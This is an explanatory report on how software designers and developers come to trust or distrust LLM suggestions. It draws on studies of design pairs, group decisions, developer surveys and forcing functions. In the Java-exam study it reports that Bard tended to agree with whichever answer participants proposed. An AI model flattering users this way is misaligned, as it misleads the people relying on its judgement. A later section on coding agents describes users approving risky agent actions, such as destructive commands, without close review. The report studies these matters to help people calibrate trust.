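Suppose there is a 10% chance that the single count is unsuitable for the bicycle app, and that replacing it after launch would take 40 hours. If spending 20 minutes on alternatives would reveal the problem half the time, it would save an average of two hours (0.1 × 0.5 × 40). With the same probabilities, spending 20 minutes on the wording of a button that takes ten minutes to change would save an average of 30 seconds. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why designers should focus their scrutiny on choices that would take a long time to reverse.

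Nobody was going to build the bicycle app, so the pairs who stayed with a first draft may have judged the stakes correctly. On a real project, the person who saves 20 minutes by not checking may not be the one who loses the 40 hours, so they have less reason to check. A deadline is a legitimate reason to check less, because time is harder to spare. A tidy diagram makes a draft seem more likely to be suitable without affecting whether it is, so it doesn't justify checking less.

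## What a human partner or team changes

A designer working alone can accept an LLM's suggestion as soon as it looks good enough, but a designer with a partner usually has to first show it to their partner, who may object. But partners can also reassure each other about a bad suggestion, or each assume that the other has checked it.

### One conversation or two

The chat tool in the bicycle study allowed only one user per conversation, so each pair had to work out how to share the LLM. Jackson and colleagues report that, of the 16 pairs who used it for their design, ten mainly shared an instance and six used separate instances while working together. Five of those six later split up to work on different sub-tasks, with or without an LLM. For example, one member of pair 1 worked on how students would move through the app while the other worked on the APIs.

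When partners shared an LLM instance, one of them typed all the prompts, often sharing their screen so the other could help word them and read the answers. Each answer then had two reviewers, which is most useful when the partners know different things. One might notice that a data model has nowhere to store a photo, while the other notices that it keeps more personal data than the university allows.

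Some typists didn't share their screens, and a partner who only hears a summary can't review the answer itself. Even partners who read the same screen don't judge the answer fully independently, because the first to say that it looks right may sway the other. They also see the same first solution, so both can anchor on it.

With separate instances, partners can compare two answers to the same question, as pair 6 did by entering similar prompts. Pair 15 instead divided up the questions, with one member asking about Google Maps during the discussion of directions and the other asking about types of database when they reached the architecture. This saves effort, but only one partner may read each answer carefully.

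The pairs chose their own arrangements, so the study can't show which one led to better decisions. The closest comparison is *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), which isn't about design. Groups of three discussed candidates and voted for one, while an LLM facilitated either the group as a whole or its members individually.

Group-level facilitation brought out more information about the best candidate than individual-level facilitation did. In half of the groups with group-level facilitation, two or three members had access to all of that candidate's outstanding qualities. But groups with individual-level facilitation were better at turning what they knew into the right choice. A shared LLM might similarly help designers pool their knowledge without helping them use it well, though the parallel is loose because facilitating a discussion is different from proposing designs.

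### Context drift

An LLM's answer depends on what came earlier in the conversation, so a small difference between two conversations can grow. Suppose the partners each ask an LLM for a data model for the bicycle app. One gets a model that stores a single count of free spaces, and the other gets a model that stores parking sessions. When they then ask for matching APIs, the first gets operations that raise or lower the count by one, and the second gets operations that start and end a session. After a few more requests, the partners have two designs that don't fit together.

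When partners use separate LLM instances, their designs can diverge, a problem called context drift. This happened to Pair 9, which had the LLM write its whole design, after both partners had entered similar prompts. They switched to a shared instance, with one partner typing all the prompts. This kept the design consistent, but the pair no longer had a second answer to compare.

Drift can be hard to notice because each partner's design may be internally consistent. A partner who checks their APIs against their own data model will find nothing wrong. The mismatch appears only when the partners compare their work. Drift could also distort their trust in the LLMs. If one partner's LLM produces something that looks strange to the other, the second partner may conclude that the LLM is unreliable when it is following an earlier decision in its conversation with the first partner.

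Different answers are useful if partners compare them at the start, when they are still two options to choose from. If the partners wait an hour, they have to merge two designs or throw one away.

Working apart can cause a similar problem even when only one partner uses the LLM. In pair 12, one member worked on the object model while the other continued using the LLM for another part of the design, and they had to negotiate to make the parts fit. This problem predates LLMs, but an LLM lets each designer produce much more before the partners next compare their work. Jackson and colleagues report drift in several pairs, but they describe two LLM conversations diverging only in pair 9.

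### Wrong assumptions and impartial advice

A partner can also help before the LLM suggests anything. A member of pair 4 thought that without a partner, ChatGPT would have gone astray because of the wrong questions or "the wrong assumptions I might have".

A designer might wrongly assume that students must register their bicycles and ask the LLM for a table of registered bicycles. The LLM could return a good table, and checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake in the request. A partner who had read the requirements differently could ask why the app needs registration.

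Pair 4's comment is a plausible guess about what would have happened, not a comparison with working alone. The pair also used the LLM only for information, so it was less likely to mislead them than if it had been writing the design.

In the design course, team 180 said it had to "mull over" the benefits and consequences of including each suggestion. When team 155 was torn between two options, the members asked ChatGPT for its own solution and compared it with theirs.

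Team 122 valued ChatGPT as "an impartial platform for idea growth and confirmation". Jackson and colleagues suggest that this could improve team dynamics, since students often struggle to work together. It is appealing because nobody's feelings are hurt when the team rejects ChatGPT's idea. Zhang, Sun and An (2025), in *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?*, report that in classroom debates where teams of five shared one laptop with ChatGPT, the tool reduced students' social anxiety but also brought information overload and a risk of dependence.

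However, an LLM can still give a biased answer even though it has no personal stake in the argument. Its answer depends partly on how the prompt describes the options, and whoever types the prompt can describe their own option more favourably, even without meaning to. Two teammates who disagree might each get ChatGPT to support them. A team that mainly wants confirmation may trust a biased answer more because the LLM seems impartial. Team 122's comment also came from only one of 36 teams and was part of graded coursework.

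### Understanding a suggestion or taking it on trust

None of the design studies compared pairs with individuals, so they can't show whether two designers catch more of an LLM's errors than one. Research on programming gives some idea of how a human partner differs from an AI one.

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 19 computer science students to work in pairs without AI (six pairs) or alone with GitHub Copilot (seven students), which suggests code as the programmer types. The students had 45 minutes to write missing functions for a password manager, and those working alone thought aloud as they worked.

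The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each of which began when someone needed or offered knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. In "assimilation", the person understood the contribution and might restate it in their own words. In "trust", the person accepted it without fully understanding it, for example by saying that if Copilot suggested it, it must be right. "Trust" here means an act of acceptance, so it is closer to reliance than to trust as an attitude.

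The pairs had 210 episodes (35 per session), and the Copilot users had 126 (18 per session). The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot. The number that ended in trust per session may have differed much less, because the pairs had almost twice as many episodes per session.

About one in eight of the human pairs' episodes ended because the partners got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot. Copilot also sometimes helped people find their own mistakes. Most of its users forgot to commit, or permanently save, their database changes. When Copilot suggested a commit in one function, they realised that their other functions needed one too.

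Welter and colleagues measured whether people understood contributions, not whether the contributions were right. Someone can understand a bad suggestion and still accept it. With only 13 sessions, a few unusually trusting Copilot users could account for much of the difference. This version of Copilot also mainly offered code, whereas a human partner could answer questions and explain their reasoning.

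The most important limitation for software design is that no pair in the experiment used AI. The results suggest that people question a human partner's contributions more than Copilot's, but they don't show that two people question an AI's contributions more than one person does.

### Whether groups are harder to mislead

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who received the same AI advice. Participants recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that is not an LLM. Ninety-three people decided alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

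| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's prediction | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Made a correct final prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when its advice was good and less accurate when it was bad, but the small difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

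One possible reason is how groups used the AI's prediction in their chats. Some used it as a tiebreaker, and one member wrote "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Others began by discussing the prediction, which was always the first message in the chatroom.

The effect of a second person depends heavily on how the two partners settle disagreements. The table shows what would happen under two simple rules if the partners judged each suggestion independently and each made errors at the same rates as the individuals in this experiment.

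| Who decides | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 53% | 37% |
| Two people, who accept if either wants to | 78% | 14% |
| Two people, who accept only if both want to | 28% | 60% |

(For example, if each partner accepts a flawed suggestion 53% of the time, both accept it 0.53 × 0.53 = 28% of the time.)

A pair that uses the AI as a tiebreaker follows the first of these rules, because the AI's suggestion wins whenever either partner supports it. The groups' actual error rates, 68% and 24%, fall between those of one person and those of a pair following this rule. This doesn't prove that tiebreaking caused the difference. Just over half of the groups had three members, and group members' judgements aren't independent, because people looking at the same case often make the same mistake.

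If either partner can veto an LLM's suggestion, the pair will accept fewer bad suggestions but also reject more good ones. Two designers might therefore accept an easily reversed suggestion if either of them likes it, but require both to agree on a data model that would be hard to replace.

Partners can do better than either rule if the one who sees a flaw can convince the other. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging result with logic puzzles, where people can often show why an answer is wrong. Twenty-two students worked alone and 24 worked in six groups of four, though some of the published figures imply seven groups. All saw answers from a simulated chatbot that got 13 of the 19 puzzles right.

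The groups were misled less often. Their final answers were correct 75% of the time when they discussed a puzzle before seeing the chatbot's answer and 79% when they saw its answer first, compared with 69% for individuals. But there were very few groups, and those who saw the answer first had two minutes for discussion instead of one, so the difference between 75% and 79% is little evidence that the order matters.

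Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with other people improves performance more than AI does, but in the groups that talked first, errors fell more after members saw the chatbot's answer than after discussion. The members' private answers, weighted by confidence, gave 38 errors out of 76. Discussion reduced this to 32, and seeing the chatbot's answer then reduced it to about 19.

Whether people can show each other that an answer is wrong may explain the difference between the two experiments. Nobody can demonstrate in a chatroom that a defendant won't reoffend. Software design has both kinds of problem. One partner can easily show the other that an interface definition has no place for a photo, but they could argue for a long time about whether students will forget to tell the app when they leave. A partner is therefore likely to help more with missing features than with choices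 whose effects appear months later.

### When an AI agrees with the team

Gor and colleagues studied 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. For each question in the collaborative rounds, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They didn't adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the reoffending experiment, which didn't record a first answer for each case. The trivia players were also experienced, and their questions had definite answers.

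Although the average rates were low, teams whose first answer was wrong missed the chance to correct it 64.5% of the time when one of the AIs gave the same wrong answer. Such cases must have been rare, probably fewer than one in ten of the chances for help, because the overall rate was so low. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one abandoned it more than 10% of the time.

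The teams seem to have given agreement too much weight when it supported what they already believed, though agreement is often good evidence. Designers could easily do the same. A pair that plans to store a single count may become sure of it when the LLM also proposes a count, and then dismiss a second LLM conversation that proposes parking sessions. The first LLM's agreement is even weaker evidence if the pair mentioned the count in its prompt.

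A teammate can sometimes keep a team from settling on a wrong answer that an AI agrees with. On one question, one of two AIs gave the players' answer with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. One player trusted the second AI's explanation more because it cited the text of the question. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct.

Every player belonged to a team, so the study can't show how much teammates helped. A player working alone might have changed their mind for the same reason, or might have missed the citation.

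### Trust between colleagues

Many people who depend on a design weren't present when their colleagues accepted the LLM's suggestions. They see a finished class diagram and have to decide how much to trust the colleague who approved it.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* provides some evidence of how professionals make this judgement, though mostly about code. The researchers surveyed 158 software engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, with 95 people taking part both times. All of them used AI assistants, so the survey leaves out people who avoid them.

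One engineer used AI to help with questions but didn't trust an answer enough to "hang my reputation on it", and always looked for support elsewhere. Concern for reputation can encourage engineers to check AI answers when colleagues are likely to learn who made a mistake. It is less useful when a design fails years later, after its author has left the company.

Another engineer said that when reviewing code from a developer who used AI heavily, they trusted that person "much less" to know exactly what the code was doing. A third worried that junior colleagues left alone with AI would "pursue inappropriate solutions to the wrong problems much further". These are individual comments, and the researchers didn't count how many participants agreed. But poor maintainability, which makes code hard to change later, often harms colleagues more than the original author, and the share of engineers whose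 main concern about AI was maintainability rose from 3% to 19% between the two surveys.

The reviewer's doubts are reasonable. A clear, detailed class diagram used to be fairly good evidence that its author had thought about the system, because drawing one took thought. An LLM can now produce the same diagram for someone who couldn't explain it. But how much a designer used an LLM is a poor measure of how well they understand the design. Pair 7, for example, produced its entire design in the chat tool but insisted on checking the output. A reviewer could learn more by asking the designer why the data model stores parking sessions and what would happen if it didn't.

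Trusting people less because they use AI may also give them a reason to hide it. Reviewers would then lose information about which parts of a design need a closer look.

People in a team may also feel less responsible for what they accept, because they can blame the AI or each other. Chiang and colleagues found only limited signs of this. When a final prediction was correct, group members gave the AI more credit, and themselves less, than individuals did. When it was wrong, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much responsibility they assigned to themselves or to the AI. But participants made these judgements in a survey about strangers' cases, where a wrong answer cost them a 40-cent bonus. Designers who have to explain a failed system to their employer may divide the blame differently.

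## How distrust arises and how trust changes with use

Distrust can affect how a designer uses an LLM before it has answered anything. It may be one reason pair 11 hardly used the LLM for the bicycle app. Such distrust is hard to correct because a designer who doesn't ask never finds out that the answer would have been good. Too much trust is easier to correct, since the designer keeps seeing the LLM's answers and some will be visibly wrong.

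Bad luck alone can lead designers to distrust an LLM. Suppose an LLM's data models are sound 80% of the time, and each designer tries it three times and gives up if at least two of the data models are flawed. Even if the designers judge every data model correctly, about 10% of them will give up (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). The others keep using the LLM and gradually learn how good it is.

### What trust and distrust rest on

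Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, also reserve "distrust" for an active expectation of failure or harm. They reviewed 18 papers on trust in LLMs for software engineering and 70 on trust more broadly, then surveyed 25 people who use LLMs for programming.

They sort the reasons for trust under Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's three headings. Ability covers accuracy, efficiency and reliability, or working correctly over time and in varied conditions. Benevolence covers the intentions behind the model and whether it serves the user's interests, including long-term ones. One survey respondent didn't want the model to take over their job, and another feared losing programming skill by relying on it. Integrity covers how a company builds and runs the model, including whether the training data is biased and what happens to users' prompts.

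A designer can distrust an LLM on one of these grounds and still trust it on the others. For example, they may expect it to produce a good data model but refuse to paste in a client's confidential requirements, because they don't trust the company that runs it to keep the requirements private. Getting more good data models shouldn't change the designer's mind about this, since they aren't evidence about privacy.

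Of the 25 respondents whom Khati and colleagues call domain experts, 40% were students and only 16% were engineers. The questions covered three coding tasks but not software design. For every task, respondents chose accuracy most often from nine possible reasons for trust. Trust seemed to vary by task, with 75% trusting LLMs to write tests, 54.5% to repair programs and 52.9% to write code.

Khati and colleagues conclude that trust depends heavily on the task. That is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. People answered only about tasks they had used an LLM for, and the percentages are consistent with 9 of 17 people for writing code and 6 of 11 for repair. The 75% for tests would be 9 people if 12 answered. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

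Sixty percent of the participants struggled to distinguish trust from trustworthiness or didn't recognise a difference. When a designer says "I don't trust it", they may be describing the LLM's record or their own attitude, and each needs a different response.

### Warranted and blanket distrust

Distrust is warranted on tasks where the LLM often fails. Generated class diagrams, for instance, have been weaker on relationships than on classes, so a designer has reason to expect mistakes in the relationships. Wang and colleagues conclude from their GitHub conversations and survey that LLMs are currently more useful for exploring and refining designs than for fully automated design. They cite incomplete knowledge of the project as one limitation. For this reason, a designer could reasonably distrust an LLM's architecture recommendation but accept its explanation of a design pattern.

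Blanket distrust applies to everything an LLM produces and persists even after it answers correctly. It can begin with an untested assumption. In *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* (Qian and Wexler, 2024), engineers took a ten-question exam in 2023 on their company's Java coding style and could use Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini. Many assumed that Bard wouldn't know the company's conventions because it had learned from public data, and some rejected it for that reason. The company had published its style guide, but none of the engineers checked. When the researchers gave Bard the questions and possible answers, it scored 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.89 for the engineers.

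Distrust that persists after a few good answers can be reasonable. If a designer has judged 20 architecture suggestions and found ten of them flawed, three good ones in a row raise the share of sound suggestions only from 50% to 57% (13 of 23), so the designer should still expect many failures. But if those 20 suggestions came from GPT-3.5, they are weak evidence about a current model, and the designer would learn more by trying that model on a few problems they have already solved.

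### Errors people notice and errors they miss

People can adjust their trust only to the errors they notice. A designer who misses a flaw counts the answer as a success. If the designer never mistakes a sound answer for a flawed one, then

share of answers that seem sound = 1 − (share that are flawed × share of flawed answers noticed)

Here are two tasks with invented numbers:

| Task | Answers that are sound | Flawed answers noticed | Answers that seem sound |
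|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about database products | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Data models | 60% | 25% | 90% |

This designer will trust the LLM equally on both tasks, even though it fails four times as often on data models. More use won't help, because the designer will inspect the thousandth answer the same way as the first. A colleague who notices every flaw will find that only 60% of the data models are sound. The two may then disagree about how far to trust the LLM because one spots flaws that the other misses.

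Many flaws in software design take months to appear, so designers probably learn mostly from the obvious ones. One engineer in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* admitted to having been overconfident when an AI tool got some YAML templates "completely wrong". YAML is a text format often used for configuration files, and many mistakes in it show up as soon as a program reads the file.

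The student from team 146 who had expected to use whatever ChatGPT produced also had a visible failure to learn from. Jackson and colleagues report that the student admitted taking its responses "too seriously" and felt "some panic" when the results weren't satisfying. The team later described ChatGPT as "a good polisher, examiner, and narrator, but never the sole producer". This trust is more specific because it separates the jobs ChatGPT could do from the one it couldn't. If ChatGPT had given the student a plausible but bad design, the student's initial trust might have lasted much longer.

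Errors in code can be hard to see too. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 45% of developers named answers that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, making it the most common one. These responses reflect only the errors that developers had noticed.

A single plausible error may lower trust in much more than the answer that contained it. Stack Overflow's *What the AI trust gap means for enterprise SaaS* argues that a few such errors lead developers to lose confidence in AI in general and inspect everything closely. The article offers no data on this, and the company has a commercial interest in presenting human answers as more trustworthy. Some wider doubt is justified, though, because a designer who discovers a flaw in a data model they approved months earlier has learned that their own checking can miss such flaws. They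 should also recheck other designs that passed the same check.

Other errors may leave trust unchanged because people blame themselves, as some of the programmers described earlier did. One of the engineers taking the Java exam, for example, wondered whether they had misinterpreted Bard's output.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

LLMs can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to this. The study showed 577 American adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams of three to seven connected boxes. Each person saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

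Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. This gives people a reason to bid what using the tool is worth to them. Someone who cared only about their average winnings would bid $0.50 times their estimate of the probability that the tool would succeed.

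| Failures seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Bid as a share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People relied only a little less on the tool after seeing more errors. The success rate they saw fell by 40 percentage points, while their bids fell by only 12 points as a share of the reward. Those who had seen just one failure seem to have bid far too little. But participants watched attempts with someone else's prompts in the first stage and had to write their own in the second, so they may have doubted their own ability. Some may also have disliked gambling.

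The difficulty of the failed tasks made little difference to bids, which averaged $0.23 after failures on easy tasks and $0.25 after failures on hard ones. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to do more damage because they are more surprising. Those failures did more to lower people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them, but there was no clear difference in bids.

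Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on whether a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what people expect, and on how clearly people can see that pattern. People rely on calculators, which are nothing like human beings, because they know what calculators can do. In the experiment both patterns were fairly easy to see, which might explain the similar bids, but the researchers haven't yet tested this explanation.

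Design work would be a harder test because a data model has no target to match, whereas participants in the experiment learned after each attempt whether the diagram matched one. An LLM's successes and failures are also unlikely to follow a task's difficulty closely. If a human colleague got a simple login table wrong, a designer would have reason to worry about that colleague's plan for a payment system. The same mistake from an LLM is weaker evidence about its payment system. An excellent payment system is also weaker evidence that the LLM's simple tables are right than it would be for a person. Designers who generalise from one kind of task to another as they would with a colleague can therefore trust an LLM too much or too little.

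### When reliance and trust move apart

The Java exam also shows that people can rely on an AI more while saying they trust it less. For half of the questions, the 76 engineers answered with Bard first and could then revise their answers using documentation and search engines. For the other half, the order was reversed. They then saw the correct answer and an explanation, which is far better feedback than designers normally get. Their ratings of Bard were mostly neutral before the exam and significantly less trusting after it. One engineer said they would probably stop using Bard because it was incorrect. Yet the engineers, especially the novices, relied on Bard more as the exam went on.

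Qian and Wexler think the lower ratings reflect better calibration. They may be right, since most of the engineers had rarely or never used an LLM for programming at work. But Bard's own score suggests it could have helped them a great deal. It was much less helpful with the prompts they typed. The exam software made it hard to copy the possible answers, so some participants asked about one answer at a time, and Bard tended to agree with whichever they proposed. Participants may have judged Bard accurately as they used it, but not what it could do with better prompts.

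Convenience probably explains some of the growing reliance. Participants reported less mental effort with Bard, and one who felt tired decided to start copying and pasting the questions.

Experts distrusted Bard more than novices did, but their distrust reduced their use of Bard more than it improved their judgment of its answers. It helped when the answer was in the style guide, because they consulted the guide instead. But experts were also less likely to use Bard to correct a wrong answer, and when they did use it, they were as likely as novices to abandon a right answer because of its response.

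The study describes a 2023 chatbot and sessions of about an hour. Trust often seems to rise with longer use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that students' average trust in GitHub Copilot rose over a lecture and a ten-day project. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey, found somewhat higher trust among heavier users. Of the developers surveyed, 36% said they often trusted their tools more than themselves, and 47% disagreed. Most (58%) worried about relying on AI too much, and heavier and lighter users worried to a similar degree.

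A survey at one point in time can't show that use increases trust. People who already trust an AI tool will probably use it more, and those who lost trust may have stopped using it. Even if use increases trust, the reason could be that the answers were good or that users didn't notice the flaws.

### What developers said in 2026

The largest recent survey of developers' trust is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), whose question about trust received 14,304 answers. The survey covers AI output in people's work generally, not design in particular.

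| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four "trust" answers to get 87%, and contrasts this with 31% a year earlier. Most of the increase probably comes from the new wording. In 2025, the company asked whether people trusted the accuracy of AI output, with answers from high trust to high distrust. Thirty-three percent trusted it, 46% distrusted it and about a fifth did neither. A developer who thinks AI is often wrong, but uses it where mistakes are easy to catch, would probably have chosen distrust in 2025 but would count towards the 87% in 2026.

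The 2025 and 2026 answers can't be compared fairly because the questions differ. In 2026, 22.9% trusted AI for many tasks, whether or not those included important decisions. That is less than the 33% who trusted its accuracy in 2025, but it doesn't show that trust fell.

The 31% figure doesn't match Stack Overflow's own articles on the 2025 survey, which put the share who trusted AI's accuracy at 33% or 29%. *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 31% as the share who *distrusted* it in 2024. The company may have mixed up the two or used a different group of respondents.

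The share of respondents who view AI tools favourably was steadier, at 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Even this comparison is rough. Our World in Data points out that the respondents aren't a random sample, since frequent Stack Overflow visitors are more likely to see the survey. The number of responses also fell from more than 49,000 to 30,903.

The most useful result for software design may be that nearly half of the respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its output. Designers seldom can. A developer might give this answer while thinking of a function with good tests, so their answer doesn't show whether they would trust the same LLM with a data model.

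### What people approve when agents do the work

A designer using a chat window decides whether to accept an answer. One using an agent must also decide how much the agent may do without asking and which of its actions to approve. Allowing an action can also mean accepting a design decision, because an agent that changes a database's structure may be making one.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half used agents every day. More gave their agents a lot of autonomy for testing (53%) than for planning (34%). This fits the idea that people trust AI more where they can check the results.

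But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between the 11 activities explained only 2.1%. Some developers may give agents more freedom whatever the task, which would be poor calibration, but they may also have better agents or less risky projects. The remaining 70.3% could include sensible choices that vary from person to person, such as one developer giving an agent freedom with tests and another with documentation.

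Developers intervened mostly because of errors in the agent's judgement. Sixty-five percent stepped in because it misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. People may watch less closely for such commands, or agents may attempt them less often.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The seven kinds included reading secret files, running destructive commands and changing database or production settings. Among other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

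Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Something else about the people who hear of such problems may explain it, since hearing about them probably doesn't make anyone careless. As with the security students who distrusted AI-generated code and submitted it anyway, general worry didn't lead to closer review when it was needed.

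Approving an agent's action without checking it closely can be reasonable if the agent is working on a copy of the system where it can do no harm. About half of the developers restricted their agents' access, but those who granted more autonomy were no more likely to use such safeguards.

Wu and colleagues also cite records of millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. They may have learned to trust it with routine work and watch for signs of trouble. A simpler explanation is that an agent that doesn't stop for approval gives people more chances to interrupt it.

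### Where architects keep AI out

The 22 people in the focus group on software architecture, held at a conference in Germany in July 2026, largely agreed that trust should depend on how critical a decision is. One of them defined criticality as uncertainty combined with the cost of changing the decision later. One was willing to accept things they didn't fully understand if they could estimate how far the damage might spread. Another became "more scared" as a system got closer to production and millions of users. An architect can use cost to decide how much to check, but not to judge how likely the AI is to be wrong. Someone who trusts an LLM a great deal may still closely check the suggestions that would be most expensive to change later.

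*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* reports several ways participants exclude AI or limit its role. One participant's organisation has a document of rules for both developers and agents, such as which technologies to use, and only people may edit it. The group also wanted people to make the final decisions about a system's overall structure, with AI suggesting and comparing options. One reason was that AI doesn't know a company's strategy or its team's skills. This distrust is warranted because it concerns specific information the LLM lacks, and it should weaken if the architects can supply that information.

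Some participants avoid AI for tasks they enjoy or want to stay good at, so an architect who draws a class diagram by hand may still trust the LLM to draw it well. One participant, by contrast, asked why they should do something the AI could do.

Several participants thought of AI as a junior colleague or a subcontractor. One said that automated quality checks apply "the same level of distrust" to AI code as to human code. This is sensible for code, but the checks won't catch a data model that passes the tests but doesn't suit the users. Thinking of AI as a colleague also encourages people to assume that an LLM that can do hard tasks can do easy ones, which isn't always true.

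The researchers also warn of what they call fly-by approval, in which people approve an agent's frequent requests without thinking, much as they dismiss cookie banners. This is their interpretation, but it fits what Wu and colleagues' participants reported about themselves. The focus group data are what people said in a 90-minute discussion, not observations of their work. Of the 18 participants who described their background, 12 were academics.

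Staying in practice may also help architects keep their trust calibrated. Participants worried about losing their skills and their understanding of the systems they are responsible for. Suppose 60% of an LLM's data models are sound, and an architect who once noticed half of the flawed ones now notices only a quarter. The share that seem sound to the architect rises from 80% to 90%, so the LLM appears to have improved.

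## What helps people rely on the right suggestions

Telling designers to distrust an LLM would reduce overreliance, but it would also make them reject more sound suggestions. Suppose 80% of an LLM's suggestions are sound, and a designer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones. The designer decides correctly 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). If a warning lowers both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points, the share of correct decisions falls to 68%.

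A useful remedy therefore has to help people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether any remedy does this for software designers, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

### Teaching design before introducing the LLM

Students in the design course learned 11 expert practices before the instructors introduced ChatGPT. Jackson and colleagues saw signs of six of them in the traffic simulator project. Students focused on the essence of the problem, filled gaps in their knowledge, generated alternatives, moved between problem and solution, solved simpler problems first, and simulated how the design would work. The researchers saw no clear sign of four others, including thinking about what they were not designing. The last, which concerns delivering running code, didn't apply.

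The practices gave students criteria for criticising ChatGPT's answers. Team 183, for example, complained that general answers "often strayed from the essence of the problem". But essence and simplicity mainly help a team decide what to leave out, such as an unnecessary class, and they can also lead it to reject something useful, as team 154 may have done with the tutorial. Simulation is better for finding what is missing. A team that imagined a day with the bicycle app, including a student who takes a bicycle without recording it in the app, would discover the problem with storing a single count.

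The instructors also demonstrated ChatGPT on a problem the students had already modelled in class. Students could then compare ChatGPT's class diagram with their own, which is an easy way to show them where it does well and badly.

Jackson and colleagues recommend teaching some design before introducing the LLM, but they had no comparison group and didn't set out to measure learning. The assignment told students to use the design practices, so finding them in the coursework is weak evidence that the practices changed any decisions. The researchers also counted "generate alternatives" as applied, even though few teams asked ChatGPT for a second version of a design. To test the recommendation properly, instructors could introduce the practices first in some classes and the LLM first in others. They could then give all the students the same generated class diagrams with planted faults, and count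 how many faults students catch and how many sound parts they reject.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is an interruption that makes people think about a decision as they make it. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are examples from medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and, to reduce the carbohydrates in each, chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

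Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs gave the same information but made people answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
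| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. Under-reliance therefore seems to have risen from roughly 28% to 33%, which cancelled out most of the benefit because the AI was usually right. (This is a rough calculation, and Buçinca and colleagues don't report a test of the difference.)

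The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people pause or think, but not specifically making them answer first. The effect also depended on the measure. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole answer, including the substitute, forcing raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 9% on questions the AI got wrong, but didn't significantly reduce overreliance. On this measure, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited.

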